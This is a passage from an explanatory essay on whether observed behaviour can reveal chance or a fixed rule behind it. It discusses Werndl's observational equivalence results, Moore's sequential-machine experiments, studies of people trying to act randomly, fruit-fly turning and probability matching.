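An observer can look for a fixed rule without guessing which one by trying to compress the record, since a fixed rule with a short seed gives its output a short description. If she succeeds, she has found such a description, but failure shows only that her method didn't find one. An ordinary compression program can't shorten the first million binary digits of π, although a program of a few hundred characters prints them all.

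A better method would not remove the difficulty, because no correct checking program can certify that a string's algorithmic complexity is much greater than the program's own length. Suppose a 10,000-digit checker could correctly certify that certain strings have no description shorter than a million digits. Another program could then go through all strings in order, run the checker on each, and print the first one it certifies. This second program would be only a little longer than 10,000 digits, so it would be a short description of a string that supposedly has none. The checker must therefore either make mistakes or never certify any such string. The same argument applies to checkers of any length.

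A proof that a record is incompressible would not rule out that a fixed rule produced it. A machine that reads out a stored list of coin tosses in order follows such a rule, and its output is almost certainly incompressible.

### Any random mechanism as a fixed rule with a hidden start

The playback machine is an example of a general construction. Suppose a person answers a repeated question by chance, saying yes with probability 0.7 if she said yes last time and 0.4 if she said no. We can rewrite this as a deterministic mechanism by storing an endless list of numbers inside her before the first question, each drawn independently from between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely. At each question she takes the next number and says yes if it is below 0.7 (when her last answer was yes) or below 0.4 (when it was no).

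Suppose the list begins 0.62, 0.81, 0.35, 0.58 and her previous answer was yes. She will then say yes, no, yes, yes. The list and her previous answer fully determine these answers, and chance only affected which list she received. But for an observer who can't see the list, each sequence of answers has the same probability in both versions. For example, a yes followed by a no has probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

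The construction works for any random mechanism whose probabilities we can write down, even if they depend on past responses or on the input. In *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?*, Charlotte Werndl (2009) describes a more direct version, in which the hidden value is the complete sequence of outcomes, past and future. The rule shifts the sequence by one place at each step, and the observer sees only the current entry.

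Werndl calls this "a cheat", because the hidden state encodes the outcomes it is supposed to explain. In *On the observational equivalence of continuous-time deterministic and indeterministic descriptions* (2011), she compares it to the argument that Fred was fatally wounded at noon and therefore died later. The inference is valid only because "fatally" already implies that he died.

Even so, the construction shows that no record of behaviour, however long or irregular, can refute the claim that a fixed rule with a hidden starting value produced it. No record can favour the rewritten version over the original random mechanism either, because both give every record the same probability.

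The person's mechanism is deterministic if the list counts as part of her inner state, and random otherwise. Her answers can't show whether her brain contains anything that functions like the list.

### Coin tosses from doubling a number

Some deterministic systems produce perfect coin tosses without a list that anyone wrote for the purpose. Take a number x between 0 and 1, double it, and drop the whole-number part if there is one. At each step, record a 0 if x is in the lower half of the interval and a 1 if it is in the upper half. Mathematicians call this the doubling map. From x = 0.3 the values run 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on, and the record is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1…

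In binary, doubling a number moves its digits one place to the left, as multiplying by ten does in decimal. The first digit after the point shows which half x lies in. Applying the rule repeatedly therefore gives the binary digits of the starting number one after another.

Suppose the starting number is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the record to begin 1, 0, 1, the number must lie between 5/8 and 6/8. The probability of this is 1/8, the same as for three given tosses of a fair coin. Every other string of three digits also corresponds to an interval of length 1/8, and every string of n digits has probability 1/2ⁿ. The record is therefore observationally equivalent to fair coin tosses. Even an observer with unlimited time and computing power could not tell from the record which process produced it. No pseudorandom generator with a finite seed can achieve this.

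The rule adds no unpredictability, because all the disorder in the output comes from the digits of the starting number, x. An observer who knows x to six decimal places can predict only about twenty outcomes, because her error doubles at every step until it covers the whole interval. To predict a thousand outcomes, she would need about 301 decimal places. An ordinary computer stores x to about 53 binary digits, so if it follows the rule, it usually runs out of digits after fifty-odd steps and gives 0 from then on.

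Werndl uses a two-dimensional relative of the doubling map called the baker's system, in which a point moves about a unit square. The point's horizontal position follows the doubling map, and its vertical position stores the digits that the doubling map would discard, so the motion can also run backwards. The system describes a particle that bounces off several mirrors and keeps returning to the square. A natural way to observe it is to record only whether the particle returns to the left or right half. This gives a series of fair coin tosses, even though the particle moves deterministically.

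### Werndl's results in both directions

In Werndl's results, observing a system means recording a value that depends on its state but may leave out most of that state. Recording only "left or right", for example, leaves out the exact position. She assumes that observers can distinguish only finitely many values. A deterministic system as observed is equivalent to a random process if both have the same possible values and every sequence of those values has the same probability in both.

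A fixed rule doesn't supply probabilities by itself, so the deterministic system also needs a probability distribution over its states. The probability of a region of states might represent the share of time the system spends there in the long run, or the share of starting conditions that put it there at a given moment.

Every random process is, without further conditions, observationally equivalent to at least one deterministic system, because the cheat always works. According to Werndl, it is unknown whether every random process also has a deterministic equivalent that isn't a cheat.

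In the other direction, a deterministic system does not always have a truly random equivalent. If the observer can see the whole state, the next value is certain, so every probability in the equivalent "random" process is 0 or 1. Werndl therefore asks when a deterministic system looks random however finely people observe it, provided that they distinguish only finitely many values. For systems that move in separate steps, she proves that two conditions are enough. The first is that the rule preserves probability, so that a region of states is as probable after a step as before it. The second is that no region with a probability strictly between 0 and 1 lands exactly on itself again after any number of steps. If both conditions hold, then under any such way of observing the system, at least one value has more than one possible successor.

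The toy generator fails the second condition, because every number returns to itself after sixteen steps. An observer who could read x, and not just the digits derived from it, would see no randomness. The baker's system meets both conditions. Suppose an observer divides the square into 1,024 vertical strips and records which strip the point is in. One step stretches a strip to twice its width, so it covers two neighbouring strips, and the point is equally likely to be in either. She can predict the next nine left-or-right outcomes, which someone with coarser instruments would have taken for coin tosses, but she can't predict the next strip. The same is true with a million strips, because each step still leaves two equally likely strips.

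This result can sound stronger than it is. Suppose a point moves round a circle by the same irrational fraction of a turn at each step, about 0.618, and an observer records only whether it is in the upper or lower half. From the upper half, it moves to the lower half 76% of the time and stays in the upper half 24% of the time, so the present value doesn't determine the next one. But an observer who kept the whole record could work out the point's position more and more exactly, and would almost always predict the next value correctly. Werndl notes, however, that for a stricter class, the Kolmogorov systems, even someone who knew the infinite past of the record could not predict the next value with certainty.

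In the 2011 paper, Werndl extends the results to systems that move continuously. She proves that a probability-preserving system looks random under every such way of observing it, over every time interval, exactly when it satisfies a condition called weak mixing. One example is a ball moving without friction on a rectangular table with rounded obstacles. A steady rotation is not weakly mixing, because every point returns to its starting position after one full turn.

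Kolmogorov–Sinai entropy, which measures how much new information a system produces, cannot reliably separate deterministic mechanisms from random ones. From the 1960s onwards, mathematicians found positive entropy in deterministic systems such as billiards with obstacles, models of gases made of colliding balls, and Lorenz's equations for the weather. The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had expected deterministic systems from science to have zero entropy, and any system that reproduced the random processes found in science to have positive entropy.

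Billiards of this kind can reproduce processes that scientists routinely treat as random. In a semi-Markov process, a system stays in each condition for a fixed time and then jumps to another by chance, with probabilities that depend only on the condition it is leaving. Werndl shows that for any semi-Markov process, one can choose a ball speed and a way of observing the table that make the observed billiard equivalent to the process. As she admits in the 2009 paper, the required way of observing may be very unnatural, which limits what someone with ordinary instruments can learn from the equivalence.

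Under mild assumptions, a series of independent trials, such as coin tosses, can't match a deterministic system at every level of accuracy, because sufficiently fine observations show that the next state depends on the present one. For example, a point in a given strip can move to only two of the 1,024. But a random process in which the probabilities of each outcome depend on the one before can match the baker's system, and many others, to any chosen accuracy. Werndl concludes that nobody can tell from the general character of the probabilities whether a phenomenon is better described as deterministic or random, though she allows that there may be good arguments of other kinds.

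### Which description to prefer

The philosopher Patrick Suppes held that a deterministic description and a random one are equally good if both fit the same observations. Werndl reports that John Winnie replied in 1998 that the deterministic description is better, because any particular random process matches the system only down to some level of accuracy. As instruments improve, scientists will have to keep replacing the random process with a different one. If accuracy has no limit in principle, they can never be sure that their current random process will keep giving the right predictions, whereas they never need to replace the deterministic description.

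The strips illustrate his point. Someone who can only tell left from right will model the process as a fair coin. Someone who can distinguish 1,024 strips can predict the next nine tosses, so she has to replace the coin with a process on strips. A million strips would require yet another process, even though the rule "double x and drop the whole number" stays the same.

Werndl disagrees with both philosophers. She argues that if a phenomenon really is random, the random description is preferable even if the randomness is too small to observe. Extending the example shows how this affects Winnie's argument. Suppose that at every step some chance event nudges the particle by up to a billionth of the width of the square. An observer with 1,024 strips would hardly ever notice a difference. But an observer whose instruments could resolve a billionth would find that the new position is not exactly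 twice the old one, and the deterministic description would need replacing. So Winnie's argument assumes that finer observation will keep revealing a fixed rule, which is what the two sides disagree about.

Limits on accuracy also matter, because if nobody can ever distinguish more than 1,024 strips, the process on 1,024 strips will never need replacing. In *On choosing between deterministic and indeterministic models* (2013), Werndl accepts Winnie's conclusion for observations that are possible in principle, if there is no limit in principle on their accuracy, but says that Winnie's argument fails in practice.

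She offers a different reason for preferring the deterministic model in some cases: indirect evidence. Suppose a deterministic model applies Newton's laws to a physical system, and other Newtonian models that make similar assumptions about their own systems have already done well. Their success indirectly supports the deterministic model. If the rival random model has no such support, the deterministic one is preferable, even though both fit the direct observations equally well.

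This approach seems right, but it favours determinism only where the indirect evidence does. The success of Newtonian models is a reason to believe that a hidden rule governs a billiard ball's path, but not a person's choices, because nobody has a family of successful deterministic models of choice at that level of detail. Some related evidence, such as the unreliable synapses in Glimcher's review, even counts against determinism. The indirect evidence about a mind has to come mostly from studying the brain.

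### What experiments on a sealed machine can recover

Suppes, Winnie and Werndl discuss systems whose rules are already known. Someone who studies a mind from the outside has to work out the rule from the responses, and she may fail even if she is certain that no chance is involved. In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore asked what an experimenter could learn about a machine with a finite number of inner states by pressing its buttons and watching its outputs, without opening it.

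She can't learn how many states it has. A circuit that switches a lamp on or off at each press of a button can have just two states. Another circuit can do the same by counting the presses as 0, 1, 2, 3 and then 0 again, and lighting the lamp at 1 and 3. If both start with the lamp off, no series of presses will make them behave differently. *Deterministic Automata* (Calude, Calude and Khoussainov, 1996) gives an even simpler pair. Both machines always output 0, but one has a single state, while the other has two and never leaves the one it starts in. The paper also describes two ten-state machines that can match each other's every response, although their states can't be paired so that the inner steps of one correspond to those of the other.

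Moore also proved that an experimenter may be unable to find out which state a machine started in, even if she has its complete plan and every state differs from every other in how it can respond. *Inexhaustible uncertainty*, a text from the University of Auckland, restates the theorem. A machine with four states and two buttons, A and B, is enough to show how this can happen:

| State | Output | Next state after button A | Next state after button B |
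|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Suppose the machine is in state 1. The experimenter sees a 0, so she knows only that it is in state 1, 2 or 3. Pressing A would show her whether it was in state 1 or state 2, but states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, so nothing she did afterwards could show which of those two it had been in. Pressing B would show her whether it was in state 1 or state 3, but states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3, so she could no longer separate those. Pressing either button destroys the information she needed the other to reveal. *Inexhaustible uncertainty* compares this to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics, by which measuring a particle's position precisely loses information about its velocity.

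With two copies of the machine in the same starting state, she could press A on one and B on the other and get her answer. An experimenter who studies people can't copy a person, and asking the first question may change how that person answers the second.

She can sometimes still find out which state the machine is in now. In the example, she only needs to press A once. If the output goes from 0 to 1, the machine is in state 4. If it stays at 0, the machine is in state 1, and if it goes from 1 to 0, the machine is in state 2. From then on she can predict its response to any series of presses, even though she may never know which state it started in.

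One can also recover the smallest machine with the same behaviour by merging equivalent states, which are states that give the same outputs for every series of inputs. In the counting circuit, 0 merges with 2 and 1 merges with 3, which leaves the two-state circuit. Calude and colleagues prove that the merged machine has the fewest possible states, and that any other machine with the same behaviour and the same number of states differs only in the names of its states.

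Even this has a limit for someone who doesn't have the plan and must rely on tests. After a million presses of the lamp button, she can't rule out a larger circuit that counts the presses and stops working at the next one. Unless she knows an upper limit on the number of states, no finite series of tests can establish which smallest machine she is dealing with. She faces Turing's problem again, because she can never say that she has searched enough.

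The smallest machine that reproduces a system's behaviour is also only a summary of that behaviour, and its inner steps may differ from the system's. Psychologists have models of decision-making that use different steps but predict the same response times. Likewise, the smallest machine that returned the same lists as the sorting program would leave out the program's random pivots.

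## Order found in behaviour that seemed or was meant to be random

Disorderly behaviour doesn't prove that chance produced it. The evidence most often offered that the mind works without chance is order in behaviour where one would expect none. People who try to be random fall into patterns, and animal movements that look random turn out to have structure. One might think that a mind able to draw on chance would do so when asked to be random.

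### How people fail to be random

In a typical experiment, a person writes down imaginary coin tosses or calls out numbers as if drawing them from a hat and putting each one back. Most people switch between heads and tails too often, repeat items too rarely and avoid long runs. *Can People Behave "Randomly"?* (Neuringer, 1986) lists experiments that varied the number of options, the speed, the instructions and the participants' mathematical training. No combination reliably produced random sequences, and some researchers concluded that people cannot produce them.

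Switching slightly too often makes long runs noticeably rarer. In 100 tosses, a fair coin has about an 81% chance of landing the same way six or more times in a row. If a person making up 100 tosses switches between heads and tails 60% of the time but is otherwise random, the chance of such a run is about 46%.

Part of this bias may come from accurate experience of real chance. In three tosses of a fair coin, heads-tails and heads-heads each occur an average of 0.5 times. But heads-tails appears at least once in four of the eight possible results, and heads-heads in only three, because three heads in a row contain heads-heads twice. Anyone who learned about chance from short stretches would therefore have seen more stretches containing heads-tails than heads-heads. *A Re-Examination of "Bias" in Human Randomness Perception* reports that people's sequences clearly differ from chance in how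 often each short pattern occurs overall, but are remarkably similar to it over short windows.

### What the 2017 study measured

Zenil's remark that the brain doesn't behave like a coin-tossing mechanism came from a study in which people tried to produce random results. Gauvrit and colleagues recruited 3,429 people aged 4 to 91 through social networks, radio and journals, and gave them five short tasks on a website. Four of the tasks asked participants to be random. They made up twelve coin tosses and ten rolls of a die, pointed ten times at any of nine circles, and blackened cells in a three-by-three grid until it looked random. In the fifth task, which didn't ask for randomness, they guessed ten cards from a shuffled pack with five kinds of card.

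The researchers scored each response by its algorithmic complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints it. No program can calculate this for every string, so they used an estimate. The idea is to run an enormous number of very small programs and count how often each short string comes out. A string with a short description comes out often, because many programs print it. If it makes up a share m of all the outputs, its estimated complexity is

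−log₂ m,

so a string that makes up one output in 1,024 scores 10, and one that makes up about one in a million scores 20. The researchers then rescaled the scores so that 0 was the average over all possible strings of the same length and with the same number of symbols.

A fair coin produces every string equally often, so its average score is exactly 0. A person can score above that average without being more random than the coin. The coin sometimes gives twelve heads, or heads and tails in strict alternation, and these strings lower its average. Someone who avoids such orderly strings will score higher because she leaves out some of the strings that chance produces. Zenil told Cepelewicz that "at age 25, people can outsmart computers at generating this kind of randomness", but a higher score on this measure would not show this.

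The same problem explains why human sequences scored higher than random ones in the earlier comparison. *A comparative evaluation of measures to assess randomness in human-generated sequences* notes that short strings with high complexity usually contain every symbol about equally often. A random sequence of ten digits contains 6.5 different digits on average, and includes all ten only about once in 2,800 sequences. If a person used each digit once, the sequence would score as complex even though chance rarely produces one like it. The measure still distinguished human from random sequences well, classifying from just over 70% to more than 90% of them correctly.

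Gauvrit and colleagues found that average complexity rose until about 25, declined slowly until about 60 and then fell faster. Age explained only about 2% of the differences between people, so it is a poor predictor of any individual's score. Scores on the five tasks were only moderately related, and those on the grid task were almost unrelated to the rest. This may be because people could change their answers only in the grid task. They clicked about ten times on average to end up with about four black cells, so they were probably judging patterns as much as producing them.

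The researchers concluded in their paper that these tasks are good measures of mental abilities such as attention, working memory and inhibition (the ability to hold back an obvious response). This is a reasonable reading of the curve, but it concerns how well people control their responses and leaves open where the candidates for each response come from. Holding back the obvious candidates would improve a sequence whether they arose by chance or by rule.

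Chance and self-correction can together produce sequences with regular flaws. For example, a person might toss a fair mental coin for each response but, when the result would repeat her last answer, change it 20% of the time. She would then switch 60% of the time, and her sequences would have too many alternations and too few long runs. By Shannon's formula, each response would still carry 0.97 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin. An opponent who knew her habit could do no better than bet on a switch every time and win 60% of the bets. If her ability to notice repetitions changed with age, her randomness score would change too. These flaws would not be evidence that she lacks a random process, because she would still toss the coin for every response.

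### A sampler that leaves the same traces

The mental coin is a toy example, but psychologists have proposed a more serious mechanism of this sort. In *Explaining the flaws in human random generation as local sampling with momentum*, Castillo, León-Villagrá and colleagues (2024) proposed that local sampling explains both why people are inconsistent in tasks where they would do better to be consistent and why they are too predictable when they try to be random. In local sampling, the mind finds each new possibility by moving a short way from the last one. Statisticians use such methods to explore probability distributions that they can't draw from directly.

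The simplest version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, works like this for someone who is naming people's heights at random:

1. Start from the last height named.
2. Propose a new height by adding a random amount, usually a small one.
3. Compare how common the two heights are. If the new one is at least as common, move to it.
4. If it is less common, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. Otherwise stay put and name the old height again.

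The researchers modelled heights as a bell curve with a mean of 176.4 cm and a standard deviation of 12 cm. A proposal to move from the mean to 188.4 cm succeeds 61% of the time, and a proposal to move back always succeeds. In the long run the sampler produces each height about as often as it occurs in the population, but successive heights tend to be close together.

People do this too. In the first experiment, 20 people named a height every two seconds for five minutes, once as if every height were equally common and once according to how common heights really are. The researchers excluded a twenty-first person, who made 91% of the heights exactly one inch taller than the one before. They shuffled each person's heights thousands of times to find out what chance would have produced.

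| | People's sequences | Shuffled sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the last height | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| Moved to a neighbouring height | 22% | 7% |
| Changed direction | 47% | 65% |

The shuffled sequences change direction about two times in three because a very tall height is usually followed by a shorter one. Small steps alone would make such changes rarer. But even in the middle of the range, where a simple local sampler should go up or down equally often, people changed direction only 41% of the time, compared with 51% for the shuffled sequences.

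To reproduce this, Castillo and colleagues added three features to the sampler. The first treats the current value like a ball rolling over a landscape in which common values lie in the valleys, and each move starts with a random push. The second, which they call recycled momentum, keeps part of the previous push, so the sampler tends to keep moving in the same direction. The third runs several samplers at once, some more likely to visit uncommon values, and swaps their places at random, which produces an occasional long jump.

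The main rival explanation is that people have habits, called schemas, such as "add one to the last number", and switch between them when the sequence starts to look too regular. Castillo and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by teaching 40 people seven meaningless syllables laid out in a row or a grid. They had no old habits for these syllables, but still repeated them only 4% of the time, against an expected 15%. Those who had learned a row also favoured neighbouring syllables, but those who had learned a grid did not. In the first experiment, most people had also adjusted how often they named each height to suit the instructions, which someone trying only to be unpredictable would have had no reason to do.

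The samplers fit better than the schema model overall, but not everywhere:

| Task | Best fit by a local sampler | Best fit by schemas | Best fit by independent draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heights, all equally common | 14 people | 6 | 0 |
| Heights, as in the population | 15 people | 3 | 2 |
| Syllables in a row | 0 people | 19 | 1 |

Across the three tasks combined, the data favour local sampling over the schema model by a factor of about 10⁵⁸. This factor compares the models only with each other, so the better one may still fit badly. In most conditions the samplers repeated themselves too often, because a rejected proposal leaves them where they were. Their jumps were also generally too long. The researchers suggest that people may silently drop some repeats before speaking, but have not yet built this into the model. The schema model did better with the syllables partly because of a generous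 assumption that people can form new habits within minutes.

Every model in this comparison uses chance. The local samplers use random proposals, and the schema model applies some habits with a higher probability than others. So the results can't show that the mind contains chance, and any of the models would fit equally well if a pseudorandom generator supplied its random numbers. But the results do show that a mechanism that uses chance at every step can produce most of the flaws in people's sequences.

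### Practice, instructions and opponents

The flaws vary with the task, whereas they should be much the same if they came from a fixed limit on the mind. *Instruction effects on randomness in sequence generation* describes how widely the instructions in these experiments differ, from imagining draws out of a hat to producing something "completely jumbled". According to Castillo and colleagues, people produce more random sequences when asked to imagine tossing a coin than when asked to choose randomly between heads and tails. They also repeat themselves even less when doing a second task at the same time.

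Neuringer tested whether people could learn to respond more randomly. Seven students first pressed the keys 1 and 2 as randomly as they could, with each student making 6,000 presses. He compared their sequences with computer-generated ones on five statistics, such as the number of alternations, and every student's sequences differed from the computer's on at least two. At least one student alternated too rarely, whereas people usually alternate too often. Neuringer thought the keyboard might be responsible, because it is easy to press one key many times in quick succession.

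After this, the students saw a table on the screen after every 100 presses, comparing their statistics with the computer's. They needed between 166 and 483 of these rounds, less than six hours on average, to become indistinguishable from the computer on all five statistics. In a second experiment, four high-school students did the same with ten statistics. A stricter test then showed that they were producing too many extreme values, which they corrected with further feedback.

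Neuringer concluded that randomlike behaviour is a skill. His results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people cannot produce it, but they are little help in identifying where the variation came from. Practice might have helped the students stop interfering with a source of chance, or taught them a better set of rules. The experimenter gave them plenty of advice, for example that they were "jumping back and forth too often". *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* argues that the feedback may have worked as an instruction about what to do next.

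The students could also have passed by correcting themselves. The table sorted each statistic into five classes, which they had to fill about equally. Over 60 rounds, a random source would put an average of 12 results in each class, with a typical deviation of about 3. A student who watched the table and put exactly 12 in every class would have passed, since the test rejected only distributions too far from the expected one. The standard the high-school students had to meet didn't involve chance either, because their computer used a linear congruential generator, a larger version of the sixteen-number generator described earlier.

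Competition also makes people's choices more random. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player who switches 60% of the time will lose 60% of the rounds to an opponent who notices. In 1992, Amnon Rapoport and David Budescu compared people who played 150 rounds of this game with people who simulated 150 tosses of a coin. The players' choices depended less on their earlier choices than the simulated tosses did on earlier tosses, and were closer to random.

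The game gave the players a reason to avoid patterns, but their opponents' moves may also have given them a source of variation. A player who copied her opponent's last move would be following a rule that involves no chance. If his moves were unpredictable, her sequence would still pass every test of randomness that his did. So even perfect play in such a game wouldn't show that a player's mind produces randomness.

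Animals' variable choices may also reflect a variable environment, because experimenters often reward them partly by chance or change the rules during the task. *Mice adaptively generate choice variability in a deterministic task* avoided this problem by keeping the rules fixed, and the mice still changed how variable their choices were. This is good evidence that an animal can adjust its variability when that is useful. Both random and pseudorandom mechanisms could be adjusted in this way, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

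### Flies in a white drum

Fruit flies seem a cleaner case than people, because nobody asks them to be random and they have no idea of randomness to imitate. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, glued each fly to a small hook inside a plain white drum. The fly could beat its wings but couldn't turn, and a meter measured how hard it tried to turn. Nothing in the drum changed for 30 minutes, yet the flies kept making short, sharp attempts to turn left or right. The researchers analysed the time between these attempts in 13 flies, and in two other groups of 13 that had something to look at.

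They wanted to know whether the turns were just noise in a system that otherwise responds to what it senses. To find out, they compared the flies with three increasingly complicated models of noise:

| Model | What times the turns | How the flies differed |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson process | Chance, at a constant average rate | They had more very long gaps |
| Cox process | Chance, at a rate that itself varies by chance | The order of their gaps mattered |
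| Branched Poisson process | A cascade of ten chance processes, each setting the rate of the next | Their gaps had stronger long-range links |

The Cox process produced long gaps about as often as the flies did. To tell the two apart, the researchers shuffled each series of gaps, which keeps their lengths but destroys their order. Shuffling changed a measure of the sequence's organisation more than expected by chance for the flies, but not for the Cox process.

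By itself, the shuffling result shows only that the gaps are not all independent of one another. The process that produced them could still be random. The self-correcting coin is random, and it would fail the same test because shuffling its results would remove the excess of alternations.

The third comparison is with chance processes that have only a short memory. When unrelated random steps add up, the typical deviation grows as the number of steps to the power ½, as it did for the pooled units described earlier. The exponent is also ½ in the long run for a process in which each state depends only on the one before. All three groups of flies had exponents different from ½, so events far apart in their records were related. One version of the branched process also had a different exponent, but it was closer to ½ than those of the flies it was meant to imitate.

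Finally, Maye and colleagues tried to forecast each fly's behaviour from its own past. Their method can treat all past moments alike or give more weight to those when the fly was in a similar state. If the weighting improves the forecasts, the system is nonlinear, which means roughly that no single proportional rule relates its present state to what happens next, as in the doubling map. The weighting did improve them, slightly for the gaps and more clearly for the raw record of turning force. The researchers took this to exclude "all essentially stochastic models" of the flies' turning.

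The tests do give good reasons to reject the three noise models as the researchers set them up, and the simple picture of a fly that responds to its surroundings with some static added. They don't exclude chance, and Maye and colleagues don't claim that they do. They write of an "inevitable noise component" and say only that noise can't be the sole source of the variability. One of their own simulations illustrates the point. They built an artificial fly out of three linked nonlinear units and disturbed each unit with random noise at every step. With suitable settings, its output showed the same sign of nonlinearity as the real flies, so the forecasting test can give a positive result for a system that contains chance. (With those settings, though, its movements no longer looked like a fly's.)

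A nonlinear system can also amplify noise until the noise determines what happens. If chance nudges the number in the doubling map by about a billionth at every step, each nudge grows just as a measurement error does, and after about thirty steps it is as large as the whole interval. From then on, the outcomes depend on the nudges rather than on where the number started. An observer who measured the number to three decimal places would find clear signs of a nonlinear rule with or without the nudges.

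Maye and colleagues argue that the distinction still matters, because reducing the noise would make a noisy brain much more predictable but an unstable nonlinear brain only slightly more predictable. The doubling map supports this, since the effects of nudges a thousand times smaller would take only about ten more steps to fill the interval. So if an experimenter reduced the noise in a fly's brain and the fly remained almost as unpredictable as before, the experimenter could not conclude that noise had played no part.

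## What a stable frequency of choices can mean

An observer often has much less data than a half-hour record of a fly's turns. She may know only that someone picks option A about 70% of the time, and that this share hardly changes from week to week. This behaviour is regular in the frequency sense. A weighted coin would produce it, but so would several mechanisms that involve no chance.

Psychologists have studied one example, called probability matching, since the early 1950s. A person earns a small sum each time she correctly predicts whether a green or a red light will come on. The light is green with probability 0.7 on every trial, regardless of what came before. Many people predict green on about 70% of trials.

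Koehler and James (2014) point out in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow* that matching costs money. A matcher's prediction and the light are both green on 49% of trials and both red on 9%, so the matcher is right 58% of the time. Someone who always predicts green is right 70% of the time. A person who predicts green with frequency q, without any clue to what is coming, is right on a share 0.3 + 0.4q of trials. This share is highest at q = 1, so always predicting green does better than any mixture.

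### Five mechanisms behind one number

Each of these mechanisms would make a person predict green on 70% of trials:

| Mechanism | Rule | How it yields 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn preference (random utility) | Before each choice, draw at random how much each option appeals, and pick the more appealing one | Green comes out ahead in 70% of draws |
| Fixed preference with slips | Always favour green, but give the other answer with probability e | e = 0.3 |
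| Deliberate mixing | Settle on a probability p of choosing green, and choose accordingly | p = 0.7 |
| Pattern search | Look back to when the last few lights came on in the same order, and predict the colour that came next | Green came next on 70% of those occasions |
| Switching between fixed strategies | Follow one rule for a while, then another | Green every time for 40% of trials, strict alternation for the other 60% |

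The order of the predictions helps to separate some of these explanations. If a person makes each prediction independently, successive predictions differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) throughout the record. The strategy switcher in the last row predicts green on every trial in some stretches and alternates colours in the others. But redrawn preferences, slips and deliberate mixing can all produce the same independent predictions, and then more data of the same kind won't distinguish them. The observer has to ask other questions or change what the person knows about the task.

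### How people match

A person can predict each colour as often as it comes on without choosing at random. She can follow a rule known as win-stay, lose-shift, keeping her prediction after a success and changing it after a failure. With two lights, this means predicting whichever colour came on last. If the lights are green, green, red, green, her predictions from the second trial on are green, green, red, green. Her record therefore looks as random as the lights do. An observer can detect the rule by comparing each prediction with the previous light. The two always agree if she follows the rule, but they agree only 58% of the time if green comes on in 70% of trials and she predicts it independently at random at the same rate.

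Two experiments in *The smart potential behind probability matching* (Gaissmaier and Schooler, 2008) suggested that some matchers do use this rule. In one experiment, these were people with a low working memory capacity. Other matchers seemed to be looking for patterns. According to Koehler and James, the lights were random in the first half of the task, which Gaissmaier and Schooler used to classify people as matchers or as maximisers, who stick to the more common colour. The second half contained a real pattern, and matchers were more likely than maximisers to find it and use it to improve their predictions.

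The rule in the table shows how a search for patterns in a random sequence can end in matching. If the current run of lights has occurred once before, the searcher predicts whatever followed it then, which was green with probability 0.7. If the run has occurred three times and she predicts the colour that followed it most often, she predicts green 78% of the time. After many occurrences she will nearly always predict green. She therefore matches only while she has little experience of each run, and drifts towards maximising later. People do maximise more as the trials go on, though ordinary learning from rewards would have the same effect.

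Pattern search cannot be the whole explanation. Koehler and James describe an earlier experiment in which they told some people only that 40 draws from a bag had given 30 green marbles and 10 red ones, and showed others the draws one at a time. Some people then predicted 20 further draws one at a time, while others just stated how many times they would guess each colour. People who received and gave only totals had no pattern to find or use, yet they matched their guesses to the proportions of the colours as much as the others did.

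Another piece of support has failed to replicate. A 2004 experiment with ten people per group had found less matching among people who also had to remember digits, supposedly because the memory task interrupted their search for a pattern. Schulze, James and colleagues (2019), in *Probability matching does not decrease under cognitive load*, repeated it with 162 people and found no such effect. Gaissmaier and Schooler's result still stands, but it is a correlation. Koehler and James suggest that people may first decide to match and then look for a pattern because they need an order for their predictions.

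Their own explanation is that people who hear the odds automatically expect seven greens in ten trials, and choose their guesses to match. They tested it with ten pairs of cups. Each pair had a coin under either the green cup or the red one, and a roll of a ten-sided die with seven green faces had decided which. People made all ten guesses before anyone lifted a cup, so they had no outcomes to react to. The two most common responses were to guess green all ten times and to guess green exactly seven times.

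In a related experiment, James and Koehler had people predict either ten plays of a single game or one play each of ten different games. In every play, one outcome had a 70% chance. With the single game, 38% of people matched these odds exactly in their predictions and 44% always chose the likelier outcome. Only 3% matched the odds exactly with ten different games, presumably because people no longer thought of the ten plays as one series.

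If people chose independently on each play, with any fixed probability, their chance of picking the likelier outcome in exactly seven of the ten plays would be at most 27%. Among the people who did not always pick it, about two thirds picked it exactly seven times. That is too regular for independent draws, and many of these people probably counted out seven. Chance may still have decided which three plays got the other answer.

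### Changing tastes and slips

Choices between gambles depend on taste, whereas predicting a light has a best answer, so the random utility model is a more plausible explanation here. In this model, the probability of choosing A over B is the share of draws in which A has the higher utility. If a person draws between the two value functions described earlier, and gets the one proportional to money on 70% of occasions and the one that follows its square root on the rest, she will choose the even chance of £21 over a sure £10 on 70% of occasions.

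Random utility allows only some combinations of frequencies. Suppose she picks A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 70% of the time. Each draw ranks the three options, and a ranking can place A above B, B above C, or C above A, but at most two of these together, so the three frequencies cannot add up to more than 200%. Here they add up to 210%, which rules out random utility if she draws from the same set of preferences for every pair. A fixed ranking with slips is also ruled out if she slips less than half the time, because one of the three majorities would have to go against her ranking. Deliberate mixing could produce all three frequencies, since she could mix differently for each pair.

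A constant slip rate also can't explain why people almost never choose a dominated option. More flexible models let the error rate vary from question to question, which makes them harder to test. *Bayesian and frequentist analysis of True and Error models* (Birnbaum, 2019) explains a family of models in which a person has a true preference on each question but reports the opposite with some probability below one half.

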